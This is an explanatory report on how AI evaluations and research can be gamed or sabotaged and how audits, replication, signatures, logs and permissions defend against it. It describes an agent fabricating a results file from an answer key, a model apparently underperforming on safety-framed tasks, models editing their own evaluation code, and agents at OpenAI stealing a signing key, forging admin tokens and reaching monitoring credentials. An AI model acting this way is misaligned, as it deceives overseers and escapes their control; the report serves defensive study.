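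No kind of isolation helped when the grader counted a crash as a pass, or when the conditions for success did not match what the designers wanted. In one run, an agent had to build a grader for mathematics answers, run a particular model and report its accuracy. It never ran the model and used the answer key to fabricate the results file. Every file went through the permitted channel, so the event log contained no violation. Only an AI reviewer that examined the file caught the fabrication.

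BenchShield works only on tests adapted to the BenchFlow testing framework. The checks that use no AI take less than two minutes, but a full review costs $5 to $10 per run. BenchShield also depends on the machine that runs the test being secure, as RewardHackingAgents does, and is designed to guard only against the agent. An employee who controlled that machine could falsify both the record and the score.

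### When the error is reassuring

Most of this evidence concerns agents that made themselves look more capable. If the ability is dangerous, that kind of error tends to make a company more cautious, as with the ExploitGym scores. Errors that make a model look weaker or better behaved than it is give the company false reassurance.

Precautions against cheating can make a model seem less capable than it is. When METR counts a cheat as a failure, the model gets no credit for a task it might have been able to solve honestly. METR's estimate of 11.3 hours for GPT-5.6 Sol could therefore be too low, and a company that relied on it could underestimate what the model can do. METR also used other benchmark results and the long-term trend to judge that the model could not fully automate AI research.

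In a test of behavior, much depends on how well the grader recognizes an unsafe answer. If the true share of unsafe answers is p, the grader misses a share m of them, and it wrongly flags a share f of the safe answers, the reported rate r is:

r = p(1 − m) + (1 − p)f

In the 500-prompt example, the true rate was 4.4 percent and the limit was 3 percent. A grader that missed 40 percent of the unsafe answers and raised no false alarms would report 2.6 percent, so the model would pass without any tampering. If the same grader also flagged 1 percent of the safe answers, it would report 3.6 percent and the model would fail. Because safe answers are much more common, even a low false-alarm rate can offset a large share of the misses.

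*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports that AI graders do only slightly better than chance at judging whether a model's answer is harmful when the prompt was designed to get around the model's safety training. The researchers compared four graders with human judgments of 6,642 answers. Most of the errors they measured exaggerated the danger, partly because some attacks try thousands of prompts and eventually produce a harmless answer that the grader mistakes for a harmful one.

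The study's design also favored finding that kind of error. People labeled only answers that another automated grader had already rated harmful, so they never saw the harmful answers it had missed. They agreed about just 1,437 of the answers they labeled. *Know Thy Judge* (2025) looked for the opposite error, rating harmful answers as safe, and found that altering a model's harmful answers could make several safety graders more likely to make it.

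Inflated capability scores are probably more common than deflated ones, because training gives models more reason to look for ways to pass than to look weak. They are probably also easier to find, since solving an impossible task reveals that an agent cheated. Staff have less reason to investigate a low rate of unsafe answers, because it is the result the company hoped to see. Even a simple fault can make a model look safer than it is. An empty answer normally fails a coding test, but a safety test that counts only unsafe answers could record it as a success.

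Many tests of behavior also ask only for text, which gives the model no grading file to edit. That protection disappears if the model helps maintain the tests. Anthropic disclosed in its February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 that it had used the model extensively to debug the infrastructure for the model's own evaluation, analyze results and fix problems under time pressure. The company acknowledged that a misaligned model could influence its own tests in this way, and that hurried teams may accept code changes they don't fully understand.

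Anthropic judged the risk small for Opus 4.6 because it thought its training methods were unlikely to produce dangerous, coherent aims, and because it had found no evidence of such aims in the model. The second reason is weaker if it relies on any tests the model had helped to repair. Repeating the most important tests with evaluation code the model had never edited would provide a more independent check.

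## Can reviewers find sabotage in code and research records?

A company can also look for tampering by having someone read the research code, the results and the log of how the researcher got them. Reviewers catch ordinary mistakes this way without access to a model's internals. Research sabotage, which means deliberately making an experiment reach a wrong main conclusion, is harder to recognize because honest projects also contain bugs, dead ends and doubtful choices. In 2026, researchers at Redwood Research, which had supplied one of the outside investigators of the July incident at OpenAI, published two studies of how well people and AI models can tell sabotaged projects from honest ones.

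### Nine published codebases

Auditing Sabotage Bench (ASMR-Bench), released in spring 2026 by a group led by Eric Gan, uses the code behind nine published machine-learning results. Each result has an honest version of the code, which reproduces a key finding, and one or two sabotaged versions, which change it. An auditor receives the paper and one version of the code, which has a 50 percent chance of being sabotaged. The auditor then estimates how likely sabotage is and proposes five fixes, ranked by how promising they look.

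The auditors were three AI models (Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6) and people with AI assistance. The human auditors had 15 minutes to read the paper and an hour and 45 minutes to examine the code. They could run experiments, and they started with an audit that GPT-5.2 had written.

Gemini 3.1 Pro did best when it could run experiments too, with an AUROC of 0.77 (guessing would give 0.5). Its top-ranked fix was correct in 42 percent of cases, and at least one of its five suggested fixes was correct in 53 percent. People did about as well at finding the right fix (38 percent for the top-ranked fix and 54 percent for any of the five) and slightly worse at telling the two kinds of codebase apart, with an AUROC of 0.68. Some said two hours was not much time and that they had relied heavily on AI to understand the code.

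Most auditors were too suspicious. Gemini, GPT-5.2 and the human auditors usually put the chance of sabotage above 50 percent, partly because real research code is full of oddities that look suspicious to someone searching for sabotage. Opus 4.6 tended to be too trusting. It often rated a sabotaged codebase as probably honest even when it had found the fault and one of its proposed fixes was correct.

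Gan's group also had AI models sabotage codebases. The ones Opus 4.6 sabotaged were about as hard for auditors to tell from honest codebases as the human-sabotaged ones (the best AUROC was 0.80), but much easier to repair. The best auditor's first fix was correct 68 percent of the time.

In *Detecting Research Sabotage with Debate & Slopvestigators*, Yudelson, Oza and colleagues (2026) later tried to improve on these scores. They tested debate, in which AI models argue opposing cases before a judge, and found little or no benefit over a judge working alone. Groups of agents that each investigated one narrow possibility scored about 0.09 AUROC higher than the lone judge, but this difference could be due to chance.

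The benchmark has two weaknesses as a model of what happens inside a company. An AI auditor may remember the published result and so know what result the honest code should produce. The saboteur was also limited to changing the code, whereas a real researcher decides what to test and how to describe it.

### Ten new experiments

In *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research*, Shenoy, Zang and colleagues (2026) removed both weaknesses by starting from ten new questions about AI safety. One human expert did all the research and first tried to answer each question honestly. For nine of the questions, the expert then started again and tried to reach a different conclusion without giving the sabotage away, repeating this a second time for three of them. This produced 10 honest records and 12 sabotaged ones, each containing the final report, the code, the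 results, and a log of file changes and typed commands.

The study defined sabotage broadly to include poor experimental design, bugs in the code, misleading presentation of the results, and experiments that answered a different question from the one assigned. The 12 sabotaged records contained 33 planted flaws. Shenoy and colleagues classed 16 as minor and 17 as major, meaning they would badly distort the main conclusion until someone corrected them.

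Twenty-five people with varying experience did 104 audits, 55 of sabotaged records and 49 of unsabotaged ones. They had 90 minutes of active work for each audit and knew that half the records were sabotaged. They could run experiments with unlimited computing power, use AI agents released by June 1, 2026, and consult two audits written by Claude Opus 4.8. At the end of each audit, they gave a probability of sabotage and five guesses about what was wrong, each with a fix. They then learned the truth and could use it in their next audit.

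### What the human auditors found

The auditors assigned a median probability of sabotage of 54 percent to sabotaged records and 40 percent to honest ones. Their AUROC was 0.59, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.37 to 0.77. That interval is wide enough that they could have been guessing, or could have been as good as the best auditor on the earlier benchmark.

If a company had treated every rating of 54 percent or more as an alarm, it would have caught the sabotage in 51 percent of audits of sabotaged records and raised a false alarm in 31 percent of audits of honest ones. With a threshold of 30 percent, those rates would have been 82 percent and 73 percent.

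The auditors' stated probabilities of sabotage were also slightly less accurate than answering 50 percent every time. Researchers often measure the error in such forecasts as the average squared difference between the stated probability and the truth, counting sabotage as 1 and honesty as 0. The auditors scored 0.264, while answering 50 percent every time would score 0.25.

They were no better at identifying what was wrong. They had 155 chances to identify a planted flaw, counting each flaw once for every audit of the record that contained it. They fully identified the flaw 27 times (17 percent), partially identified it 14 times and missed it 114 times. In 22 of the 55 audits of sabotaged records, the auditor did not identify any flaw, even partially. Sixteen of the 33 flaws were missed by every human auditor.

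Extra time may have helped a little. The AUROC rose from 0.51 after 30 minutes to 0.59 after 90 minutes, but the increase could be due to chance. Auditors sometimes abandoned a correct answer. Of the 22 full identifications they had made after 30 minutes, only 13 were still complete in the final reports.

### AI auditors

Shenoy and colleagues gave the same records to nine AI models. Each model audited every record twice, with different instructions each time, and could not run experiments. The table shows three of the strongest models, with 95 percent intervals for each one's lead over the human auditors.

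| Auditor | AUROC | Flaws fully identified | Lead in AUROC | Lead in full identification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People with AI help | 0.59 | 17% | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.74 | 26% | 0.15 (−0.11 to 0.39) | 8 points (−2 to 17) |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.73 | 32% | 0.14 (−0.04 to 0.33) | 14 points (−6 to 34) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.65 | 27% | 0.06 (−0.16 to 0.26) | 10 points (−2 to 22) |

Every interval includes zero, so the study does not establish that any of these models is better than people, though the models are probably better at identifying flaws. When the researchers repeatedly resampled the ten experiments and gave half credit for partial answers, each model beat the human auditors on this measure in at least 94 percent of the samples. On AUROC, the models beat the auditors in 73 to 95 percent of the samples, depending on the model.

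The researchers had developed the models' instructions on the first four experiments, which could have inflated the models' scores. Leaving those four out widened the gap between the models and people, with an AUROC of 0.79 for Fable 5.1, 0.75 for Astra and 0.51 for people. The human auditors had AI help, but only from models older than Astra and Fable 5.1, so it isn't known how well a person would do with help from either of those two.

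AI auditors might also do better than their scores suggest if they could test their suspicions. Shenoy and colleagues cite *ResearchArena*, a 2026 study of sabotage in automated AI research, in which monitors that could run and probe the finished work detected more of the sabotage, though not all of it. Among the nine auditors that Shenoy and colleagues tested, models with higher general ability tended to identify more flaws (the correlation was 0.84). Nine related models are too few to establish a trend, and more capable models would presumably also be better at sabotage.

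A company that uses AI to audit for sabotage has to trust the auditor. Astra had the highest AUROC of any auditor in Shenoy and colleagues' study. But they cite a November 2026 report by OpenAI, which found that Astra completed fewer coding tasks framed as safety research than otherwise similar tasks without that framing. If a model puts less effort into safety work, its audits of safety research could also suffer, and a low-effort audit that misses sabotage looks much like a clean result.

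Reading at this scale also costs money. *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) reports that the outside researchers investigating OpenAI's July incident spent roughly $400,000 on AI models to analyze about 1,300 agent transcripts and the message board, or about $300 per transcript. They had to ask OpenAI several times to raise their processing limit, from 40 million tokens a minute to 400 million. Auditing an ordinary research record would cost much less, but a company whose agents run thousands of experiments would have to pay for thousands of audits.

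### Several auditors instead of one

Different auditors found different flaws, so combining their reports helps a good deal. With half credit for partial answers, a single human auditor identified 21.9 percent of the planted flaws on average. Taking the better of two auditors' answers on each flaw raised this to 33.9 percent, and taking the best answer from all of a record's three to six audits raised it to 47.0 percent. Combining a model's two audits also raised Fable 5.1's score from 37.1 to 45.5 percent and Astra's from 32.6 to 42.4 percent.

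Several short audits also seem to find more major flaws than one long one. Three people's reports after 30 minutes together identified 39.0 percent of the major flaws, compared with 25.2 percent for one person's report after 90 minutes. However, the auditors had planned for 90 minutes, and people who knew they had only 30 might work differently.

All these figures assume that somebody can pick the right answer out of the combined reports, which would be difficult. Human auditors of sabotaged records gave a confidence for 259 proposed fixes, and 195 of these matched no planted flaw. Their median confidence was 30 percent in the fixes that matched and 20 percent in those that didn't. A research team would have to test most of the proposals, each with its own experiment, although some of the unmatched ones might correct honest mistakes.

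Together, all the people and all nine models missed or only partly identified 13 of the 33 flaws, including five major ones.

### If sabotage is rare

The auditors worked on a set of records in which about half were sabotaged. In a real company the share is probably much lower, and this drastically changes what an alarm means. If p is the share of projects that somebody has sabotaged, t the share of sabotaged projects that auditors flag, and f the share of honest projects that they flag by mistake, then the share of flagged projects that are actually sabotaged is:

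p × t / (p × t + (1 − p) × f)

Suppose a company audits 1,000 projects, 10 of them sabotaged, and its auditors perform like those in the study at the 54 percent threshold. They would flag 51 percent of the sabotaged projects, or about 5, and miss the other 5. They would also flag 31 percent of the 990 honest projects, or about 307. About 1.6 percent of the 312 flagged projects would be sabotaged, compared with 1 percent of all the projects audited, so a flag is only weak evidence of sabotage.

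The first audit would take 1,500 hours. A second audit of the 312 flagged projects, by new people whose errors were unrelated to the first group's, would take another 468 hours and leave about 98 projects flagged, of which 2 or 3 would be sabotaged. For half of the first-round alarms to be correct at the same detection rate, the false-alarm rate would have to be about 0.5 percent instead of 31 percent.

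Raising the threshold may not solve this. Auditors put the probability of sabotage at 90 percent or more in only two of the 55 audits of sabotaged records and in none of the 49 audits of honest ones. A company that acted only at that threshold would miss nearly all the sabotage. Because there were only 49 audits of honest records, the false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 6 percent, which would produce 59 false alarms in the example.

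Nobody knows the real value of p. UK AISI found no unprompted sabotage in the models it tested, so p may be far below 1 percent for AI agents doing ordinary work. The share of correct alarms would then be even smaller. That share is larger when there is already a reason for suspicion. Among 1,000 projects from a source known to sabotage one in ten, 51 of 330 alarms would be correct, or about 15 percent. Audits are therefore more useful for following up a lead than for screening every project.

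An alarm also matters less if the auditor can point to the fault. Correcting a serious flaw improves the result whether or not the flaw was deliberate, and the team doesn't have to accuse anyone. Tools for finding honest mistakes could help. *To Err Is Human* (2025) describes a checker built on GPT-5 that looks for objective errors, such as miscalculations and contradictions, in papers published at leading conferences, and suggests corrections for the simple ones. But *FLAWS* (2025) tested whether AI models could locate errors that the researchers had inserted into papers, and on computer-science papers from outside machine learning, no model found more than half of the errors, even with ten guesses per error. Newer models would probably do better.

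### How far the results apply

Shenoy and colleagues present their study as a calibration point rather than an estimate of how detectable sabotage is in general. One person planted all 33 flaws, so the results depend heavily on that person's skill and habits. A researcher could answer each of the ten questions in under two weeks. Some experiments also affect the averages more than others. Without the first four, the human AUROC drops from 0.59 to 0.51.

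The saboteur had the unusual advantage of knowing the honest answer. To see how much this might matter, the researchers asked people to predict the results of six of the experiments. Weighted by the importance of each question, 40 percent of their answers were fully correct, and AI models that also made predictions did about as well. A saboteur facing a new question would therefore often not know which conclusion to steer away from. The saboteur in the study had also written down plans for some projects before doing the honest work. In seven of the ten sabotaged records with such plans, the saboteur added major flaws thought of only after that work was done. An attacker in a company would seldom get to do each project honestly first, although one who had worked on similar projects might know nearly as much.

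Poor prediction also makes sabotage harder for managers to detect. If experts are often wrong about the results of honest research, a surprising result is only weak evidence of sabotage.

Other features of the study favored the auditors. The saboteur had to sabotage every question assigned, while a real one could do honest work whenever the risk looked too high. Being able to choose may help a saboteur, because neither people nor AI models identified any part of the flaws in the two attacks that the saboteur had expected to be hardest to find. The auditors were no less suspicious of those records, with a human AUROC of 0.75, but that figure comes from only two attacks. The auditors also had an intact log that the saboteur could not edit, unlimited computing power and an hour and a half for one project.

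Telling the auditors to expect sabotage half the time probably made them more suspicious than they would be at work. Auditors who believed sabotage was rare would raise fewer false alarms and catch fewer saboteurs. It is unknown whether they would be better or worse at ranking sabotaged projects as more suspicious than honest ones, and this ability limits how useful any threshold for raising an alarm can be.

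Shenoy and colleagues think more experienced auditors might do better. Their data don't show this, but only 15 auditors with a relevant score described their experience, too few to settle the question. Scores also did not clearly improve with practice, even though auditors learned the right answer after each attempt. By contrast, Treutlein and colleagues identified every saboteur in their audits of finished models, probably because those models did not try to hide.

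### Repeating the experiment

A reviewer has to notice what is wrong with a research record, whereas a second team that answers the same question independently only has to do its own work well and compare the results.

The Redwood study offers indirect evidence that comparing separate attempts at the same question would work better, since its honest and sabotaged records are in effect such attempts. Three AI models compared the reports and scored the difference from 0, for equivalent answers, to 10, for an opposite or invented answer. Every sabotaged report averaged between 5.3 and 8.9, which Shenoy and colleagues interpret as a substantially different main conclusion. An honest replication that reached the same answer as the first honest attempt would therefore have conflicted with all 12 sabotaged reports. Auditors who read the records were hardly more suspicious when the distortion was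 larger (correlation 0.10).

This overstates the case for replication, because the saboteur set out to contradict a known answer. The study also included only one honest attempt at each question, so it does not measure how often two honest attempts would disagree. Shenoy and colleagues suggest having an AI model replicate an experiment without seeing the original results and then use its own findings in the audit, but they did not test this.

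Honest replications often fail. Over 19 days in 2026, 1,221 participants in a public challenge used coding agents to check papers accepted at ICML, a leading machine-learning conference. According to Abid's *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML*, they examined 2,226 papers and fully reproduced 266, or 12 percent. At least one claim was falsified or disputed in 23 percent of the papers, and separate teams got conflicting results for 242 papers. Many attempts were small, since Hugging Face's *Reproducing ICML 2026* (2026) offered the first 750 eligible participants $20 each in computing credit. A paper may therefore be correct even if nobody fully reproduced it.

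In *RECLAIM*, Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues (2026) ran a more controlled test on 100 papers from NeurIPS 2025, another leading conference. For each paper, they set one result to reproduce, how closely the agent had to match it, and a computing budget. Four AI agents each tried to reproduce every result once, and a separate model graded the attempts using the agents' logs and output files. The table gives the success rate of the best agent in each group of papers.

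| What the paper's authors had released | Best agent's success rate |
|---|---|
| Code, data and model weights | 41% |
| Code and data, but no weights | 27% |
| Data, but no code | 15% |

Failed attempts used only 29 percent of their computing budget on average, so most agents stopped well before their budget ran out. None of the four agents used a leading model from late 2026, and those models would probably succeed more often.

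People also struggle to reproduce papers without the original code. Salunkhe and colleagues cite an earlier effort that reproduced 162 of 255 papers this way. *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (2026) cites a benchmark of replication from the paper alone. Machine learning experts scored 41 percent on it, and the best AI agent at the time scored 27 percent.

With failure rates this high, a failed replication is weak evidence of sabotage. Suppose the company with 1,000 projects had an agent try to replicate them all, and the agent failed on 59 percent of the honest ones, as the best agent in RECLAIM did when it had everything it needed. Even if it also failed on all 10 sabotaged projects, only 1.7 percent of the 594 failures would involve sabotage. That is almost the same rate as the human auditors achieved, although the replications would not have cleared any saboteurs.

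RECLAIM counts it as a failure both when an agent never gets the software running and when it finishes the experiment but gets a different number. Only the second kind of failure produces a result that conflicts with the original. A company that followed up only on these conflicts would have far fewer cases to examine, but it would still need a third attempt, or a careful reading of the first two, to learn which result was wrong.

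Replication is also less reliable when it is more independent. Agents succeed most often when they can run the original code. Rerunning it takes little effort and can expose invented numbers or an edited results file, but it will give the same wrong answer if the fault is in the code or the design of the experiment. To check for those faults, the second team has to write its own code and make its own choices, which is where the agents in RECLAIM did worst.

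Research is hard to replicate partly because a paper leaves out many details of the work, so anyone who repeats it has to fill them in by experiment, as Falck, Sabri and colleagues explain in *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* (2026). They trained a fairly small model, Faraday, to do this by directing a larger coding agent. Faraday had an hour to recreate a missing figure from a paper. An AI judge preferred its work to that of Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 on 73 percent of machine-learning tasks, and on 60 percent of tasks from other sciences, which it had not trained on. The average improvement was modest, at 6 to 8 percent. Inside a company, a team repeating another team's work could ask for the missing details, but it would then be relying on details it had not checked.

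The replicating agent also needs checking, because it could report a match it never obtained. *Coding-agents can replicate scientific machine learning papers* (2026) argues that an agent's final message is not enough evidence of a replication, and has the agent keep a record for each result it claims to have matched. Salunkhe and colleagues also treated their agents' reports as unverified claims, and gave a zero to any number copied from the paper or written directly into the code.

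Cost limits replication to smaller experiments. No task in RECLAIM needed more than 96 hours on one advanced chip, or about $190 at the price the researchers assumed. Repeating a pre-training run that occupies tens of thousands of chips for weeks would cost too much for most purposes. Safety tests are much cheaper than training, and a company could afford to repeat the few it relies on to decide whether to release a model.

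A second attempt is also less independent if it shares inputs with the first. If both teams read the same altered file, as could have happened with the shared component in ByteDance's LlamaGen project, they will get the same wrong result. Two copies of one AI model may also share a bad tendency. For a more independent check, a company would give the work to a different model, use data and packages from a separate source, and withhold the original result until the second one is recorded.

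## Would signed records and tighter access have stopped the known cases?

Reviewing code or data helps only if the company then uses the files the reviewers saw. A saboteur can get past a careful review by swapping a file afterward. Security engineers have standard tools for detecting swaps and limiting who can make changes, and most of these tools are older than today's AI models.

### Hashes and signatures

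A cryptographic hash is a fingerprint of a file. SHA-256, a widely used method, turns a file of any size into 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. The same file always gives the same hash, but changing a single letter changes about half the bits. Finding a second file with the same hash by trial and error would take about 2^256 attempts, and nobody has published a practical shortcut.

In the 500-prompt safety test, the team could record the prompt file's hash when it approves the prompts, and the harness could compute the hash again before each run. Swapping one hard prompt for an easy one would change the hash and stop the run. The check fails if the saboteur can also edit the recorded hash, and it cannot show whether the approved prompts were any good. After its March compromise, LiteLLM published SHA-256 hashes of the releases it had audited so users could check their own copies.

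A digital signature ties a hash to a particular key. The signer keeps a private key secret and has a matching public key that anyone may have. Small numbers can show how RSA, an older signature method, works. Suppose the public key is the pair 33 and 3, the private key is 7, and the file's hash is 4. The signer computes 4^7, divides by 33 and keeps the remainder, 16, as the signature. Anyone can then compute 16^3, divide by 33 and get a remainder of 4, which matches the hash. If somebody has altered the file and its hash is now 5, the remainder no longer matches. To work out the private key, a forger has to split 33 into its prime factors, 3 and 11. Nobody is publicly known to have done this for the 617-digit numbers in common use.

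A valid signature proves that a file has not changed since someone signed it with the private key, but not that the right person signed it. OpenAI reports that on July 13, 2026, agents stole the key its package mirror used to sign login tokens, then made an administrator token that the mirror accepted. The software also has to check signatures properly. In June, the agents had given the mirror a forged token with an invalid signature, and a flaw made the mirror return a properly signed one with administrator rights.

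### Provenance records, SLSA and signed models

For software, a provenance record normally comes from the build system, which turns source code into a finished package. The system lists the package's hash, the source repository and version it used, the build instructions and other inputs, then signs the record. A user checks the signature, compares the package with the hash in the record, and checks that the source listed is the one they expected. The last check is easy to skip, but it is the one that would expose a package built from the wrong code.

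SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), a framework maintained by OpenSSF, grades how far users can trust such a record. At build level 1, a record exists, but the developer could have made it up. Level 2 requires a hosted build service to create and sign the record. At level 3, the service must also keep separate builds from affecting one another and keep its signing key away from the instructions that each build runs. Another set of levels covers the source code, and the highest requires two people to review every change.

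OpenSSF's model signing project applies signatures to AI models. A large model consists of many files, so the tool hashes each one, lists the hashes and signs the list. A company that loads the model later can check whether anyone has replaced or edited a file. The check would expose the model swap that worried Banerjee and Aarne, but not a backdoor that was already in the weights when the company signed them.

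Even a plain hash might have saved ByteDance's engineers a good deal of time. If Tian Keyu's former colleagues are right about LlamaGen, the team would have found the alteration immediately by comparing the hash of its shared language model with that of a fresh download.

### The release that LiteLLM signed

LiteLLM was already signing its container images before the October attack. Dholakia's *Announcing CI/CD v2 for LiteLLM* also described release labels that could not be moved to another image, but SLSA provenance was still only planned. 박정환 (2026), in *LiteLLM v1.107.0 공급망 공격*, a summary for Korean PyTorch users, notes that the attack happened while the new defenses were running.

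Jensen and Wang confirm that the pipeline built and signed the malicious release because the attacker had pointed it at the wrong repository. Dholakia had recommended checking each image's signature with a key taken from an unalterable version of the code. That was sound advice against a fake key, but the October attacker didn't need one because the pipeline itself signed the release.

A provenance record might not have helped either. LiteLLM's release process ran in one repository and fetched the product's code from another. A record that named only the first repository would have looked normal. The record would have exposed the attack only if it had also named the second and users had noticed that this was the wrong one.

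Comparing the release with the public source worked much better. Singh (2026), in *Compromised LiteLLM 1.107.0 on PyPI Installs a Credential Stealer and Backdoor*, compared every file in the release's source archive with the project's history on GitHub. The archive did not match the version with the release's label. It matched a slightly later version, except for five edited files. One of these, a configuration file, had an extra line that brought in the malicious code and was not in any public version of LiteLLM. The malicious files themselves were only in the finished packages, so someone reading the source archive would have had one suspicious line to notice.

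However, the other four edited files were harmless, and Singh found the same edits in honest releases. A check that flagged every difference would therefore have already flagged honest releases. Other honest releases would have failed checks too. According to LiteLLM's *v1.99.0* notes, the company built the PyPI package and the container image from different versions of the code. For version 1.86.0, LiteLLM published one unsigned image and told users who check signatures to wait for the next release. A company that relies on these checks needs suppliers whose honest releases reliably pass them, or its staff will learn to ignore failures.

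Replacing a signing key also means that users must decide whether to trust the new one. When LiteLLM changed its key on October 23, a cautious user had good reason to wonder whether the new key was the attacker's. A week later, LiteLLM added the new key's fingerprint to its incident page and noted that GitHub now showed the change as verified.

### Rebuilding software and repeating training

A reproducible build gives anyone who starts from the same source and instructions a bit-for-bit identical file. Developers have to remove differences such as the time of the build or the order in which the computer reads files. A second organization can then rebuild a release on its own machines and compare hashes, without trusting the original build system.

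Checking releases against their source code would have been a strong defense against the SolarWinds attackers, who changed the product during the build and left the source code unchanged. It might also have exposed the XZ backdoor, because the release contained a script that was not in the public repository. But XZ's releases normally included some files that the repository lacked, so a reviewer would still have had to work out which differences mattered.

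Training a large model is much harder to repeat exactly. Computers round numbers, so the order of addition can change a total. If each result is rounded to four significant digits, adding 0.4 to 1,000 twice still gives 1,000. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and the total then rounds to 1,001. Thousands of chips may combine their results in a different order each time. Each difference is tiny, but every training step starts from the weights that the last one produced, so the differences can grow. Chips also fail and restart during a long run. Reinforcement learning adds random choices by the model and responses from outside programs, both of which may differ on a second attempt.

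Banerjee and Aarne point out that a company can check a finished model's hash but has no fixed hash to compare during training, because the weights keep changing. Saving everything at each step would make the run easier to audit but would require a huge amount of storage. For a hypothetical model with a trillion weights at two bytes each, one copy takes 2 terabytes. Saving a copy at each of 100,000 steps would take 200,000 terabytes, before counting the training data and other settings, while saving one every 1,000 steps would take 200 terabytes.

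Researchers have therefore tried checking parts of a training run. Banerjee and Aarne cite Yonadav Shavit's proposal that the developer keep occasional copies of the weights and an inspector repeat short stretches of training between them. If the inspector repeats 5 of 100 stretches at random, and 10 of the 100 have false records, the chance of testing at least one false stretch is about 42 percent. The inspector also has to allow for rounding differences, which leaves a dishonest developer some room to cheat. Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024), in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, found a way to get identical results on different kinds of chips, but tested it on small models such as GPT-2. Banerjee and Aarne still regard verification during training as an open research problem.

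Repeating the training run perfectly would show that the recorded data and settings produced the recorded weights, but it would not rule out poisoned data. If an insider had altered the reward file before the company recorded the file's hash, the second run would reproduce the skewed model. Repetition is more useful against someone who swaps the data after approval or edits the weights directly.

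### Logs, second approvals and narrow permissions

An append-only log accepts new entries but does not let anyone change old ones. One way to build it is to put the previous entry's hash into each new hash:

h_i = H(entry_i, h_(i−1))

Here H is the hash function, and h_i is the hash after entry i. Changing entry 50 changes its hash and every later one. An attacker who controls the whole log could recompute those hashes, so someone outside has to hold a recent hash for comparison. Banerjee and Aarne also suggest storage hardware that can write each record only once, and a log of every filter or change a company applies to its data.

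A protected log could have given LiteLLM up to 11 days' warning. The attacker had deleted the records of the credential-stealing jobs, but Zanki (2026), in *New Evidence Shows LiteLLM Secret-Stealing Workflows Ran 11 Days Before Supply Chain Attack*, traced the jobs to October 10. Jensen and Wang think the attacker used separate stolen tokens to start and approve the release, rather than the owner's token alone, to leave fewer conspicuous log entries.

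A log also can't prevent an incident unless someone reads it in time. OpenAI's investigators later found that an agent had written an unexpected file to the package mirror on April 20, more than two weeks before the incident that OpenAI describes as the start of the trouble. The record existed at the time but did not prevent that incident. Logs must also be protected from tampering. On July 19, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for OpenAI's security monitoring tool. OpenAI does not report that the agents used these credentials to change the monitoring, but keeping them within reach of the monitored agents is a serious weakness.

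Two-person approval stops one person from making an important change alone. It works only if the two approvals are hard to steal or corrupt together. Suppose an attacker has a 10 percent chance of stealing any one engineer's token. If the thefts are independent, the chance of stealing two is 1 percent. If a single break-in exposes both tokens, the chance is still 10 percent. LiteLLM's attacker took two engineers' tokens from the same automated jobs. The same problem arises if one copy of an AI model approves another copy's work.

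Least privilege means giving each person or program only the permissions its task requires. If LiteLLM's coding agents had held a token that could only propose changes, the token would still have been worth stealing, but the attacker could not have used it to switch off the release restrictions. Permissions also have to be revoked when they are no longer needed. According to Dholakia and Jaff, LiteLLM replaced all affected and related keys after the March attack and deleted about 6,000 open branches, which are separate working copies of the code. Two months later it failed to cancel the one key that mattered. Narrow permissions are not always enough, since OpenAI's agents could rebuild their message board with only the permissions they needed to install packages.

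### The measures applied to the known cases

The table assumes that each organization had the measure in place, protected it properly and acted on the results. The second column covers checks against the publisher's official hash or signature, and the third covers comparisons with the public source or original copy.

| Case | Hash or signature | Comparison with source | Second approver | Narrow permissions | Protected log with alerts |
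|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SolarWinds | No help | Detected sooner | No help | Unclear | Unclear |
| XZ Utils | No help | Detected sooner | Unclear | No help | No help |
| PyTorch nightly | Prevented | Prevented | No help | No help | No help |
| LiteLLM, March | Prevented | Prevented | No help | Prevented | No help |
| LiteLLM, October | No help | Prevented | No help | Prevented | Detected sooner |
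| ByteDance | Detected sooner | Detected sooner | Partly prevented | Partly prevented | Detected sooner |
| Beijing deletion | No help | No help | Prevented | Prevented | Detected sooner |
| OpenAI image swap | Prevented | Detected sooner | No help | Unclear | Detected sooner |

Signatures would have exposed the March LiteLLM packages only if the company had kept its signing key away from the Trivy scanner, which could read everything else in that environment. "Prevented" in the third column applies only if users compared the release before installing it, which hardly anyone does. The ByteDance entries rely partly on the former colleagues' account. A second approver for changes to shared files might have stopped the alleged tampering with LlamaGen, but probably not interference with programs on individual machines.

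OpenAI's image swap would have been fairly simple to block. If jobs had requested the trusted image by its hash instead of its name, and checked the hash on arrival, they would have rejected the replacement.

Signatures did not help with SolarWinds, XZ or the October LiteLLM release, because in each case the attackers had gained control of the official release channel. A capable saboteur would seek the same control. Narrow permissions worked better than signatures against the two known insiders, although neither man was trying to change a model's behavior undetected.

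### What OpenAI says it changed

Most of OpenAI's plan after the July incident aims to contain agents. OpenAI is restricting outgoing connections across its research clusters and blocking high-risk jobs from reaching the open internet, even indirectly through other services. Untrusted code from models must run in separate virtual machines, with one set of network controls around the sandbox and another around the whole cluster. OpenAI is also isolating, restricting or replacing the shared services that high-risk jobs can still reach.

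The last of these changes bears directly on integrity, because one job could use the shared package mirror to alter what another received. New sensors and decoys should also make it easier to spot an agent that gains extra permissions. OpenAI says it is filtering synthetic training data more strictly for examples that could teach a model to misbehave, which addresses one way a bad model could affect its successor. Its published action plan does not list signed container images or fixed hashes for test files, which would have dealt with the image swap most directly.

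OpenAI has also extended its monitoring of models' written reasoning to reinforcement learning and evaluations of its most advanced models. The monitors look for sabotage, deception and attempts to escape. The company aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of a monitor flagging something serious. If they cannot establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false, the company expects them to pause the work.

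That rule would have made a large difference on July 19. The first alert came at 12:03 UTC, but staff didn't begin stopping the tests until 17:37. Under the new rule, they should have paused the tests by about 13:00, before the agents read the 956 secrets at 14:43 and took over a live test target shortly before 17:00. The rule would also make it harder to let a test continue after an alert, as staff did in June.

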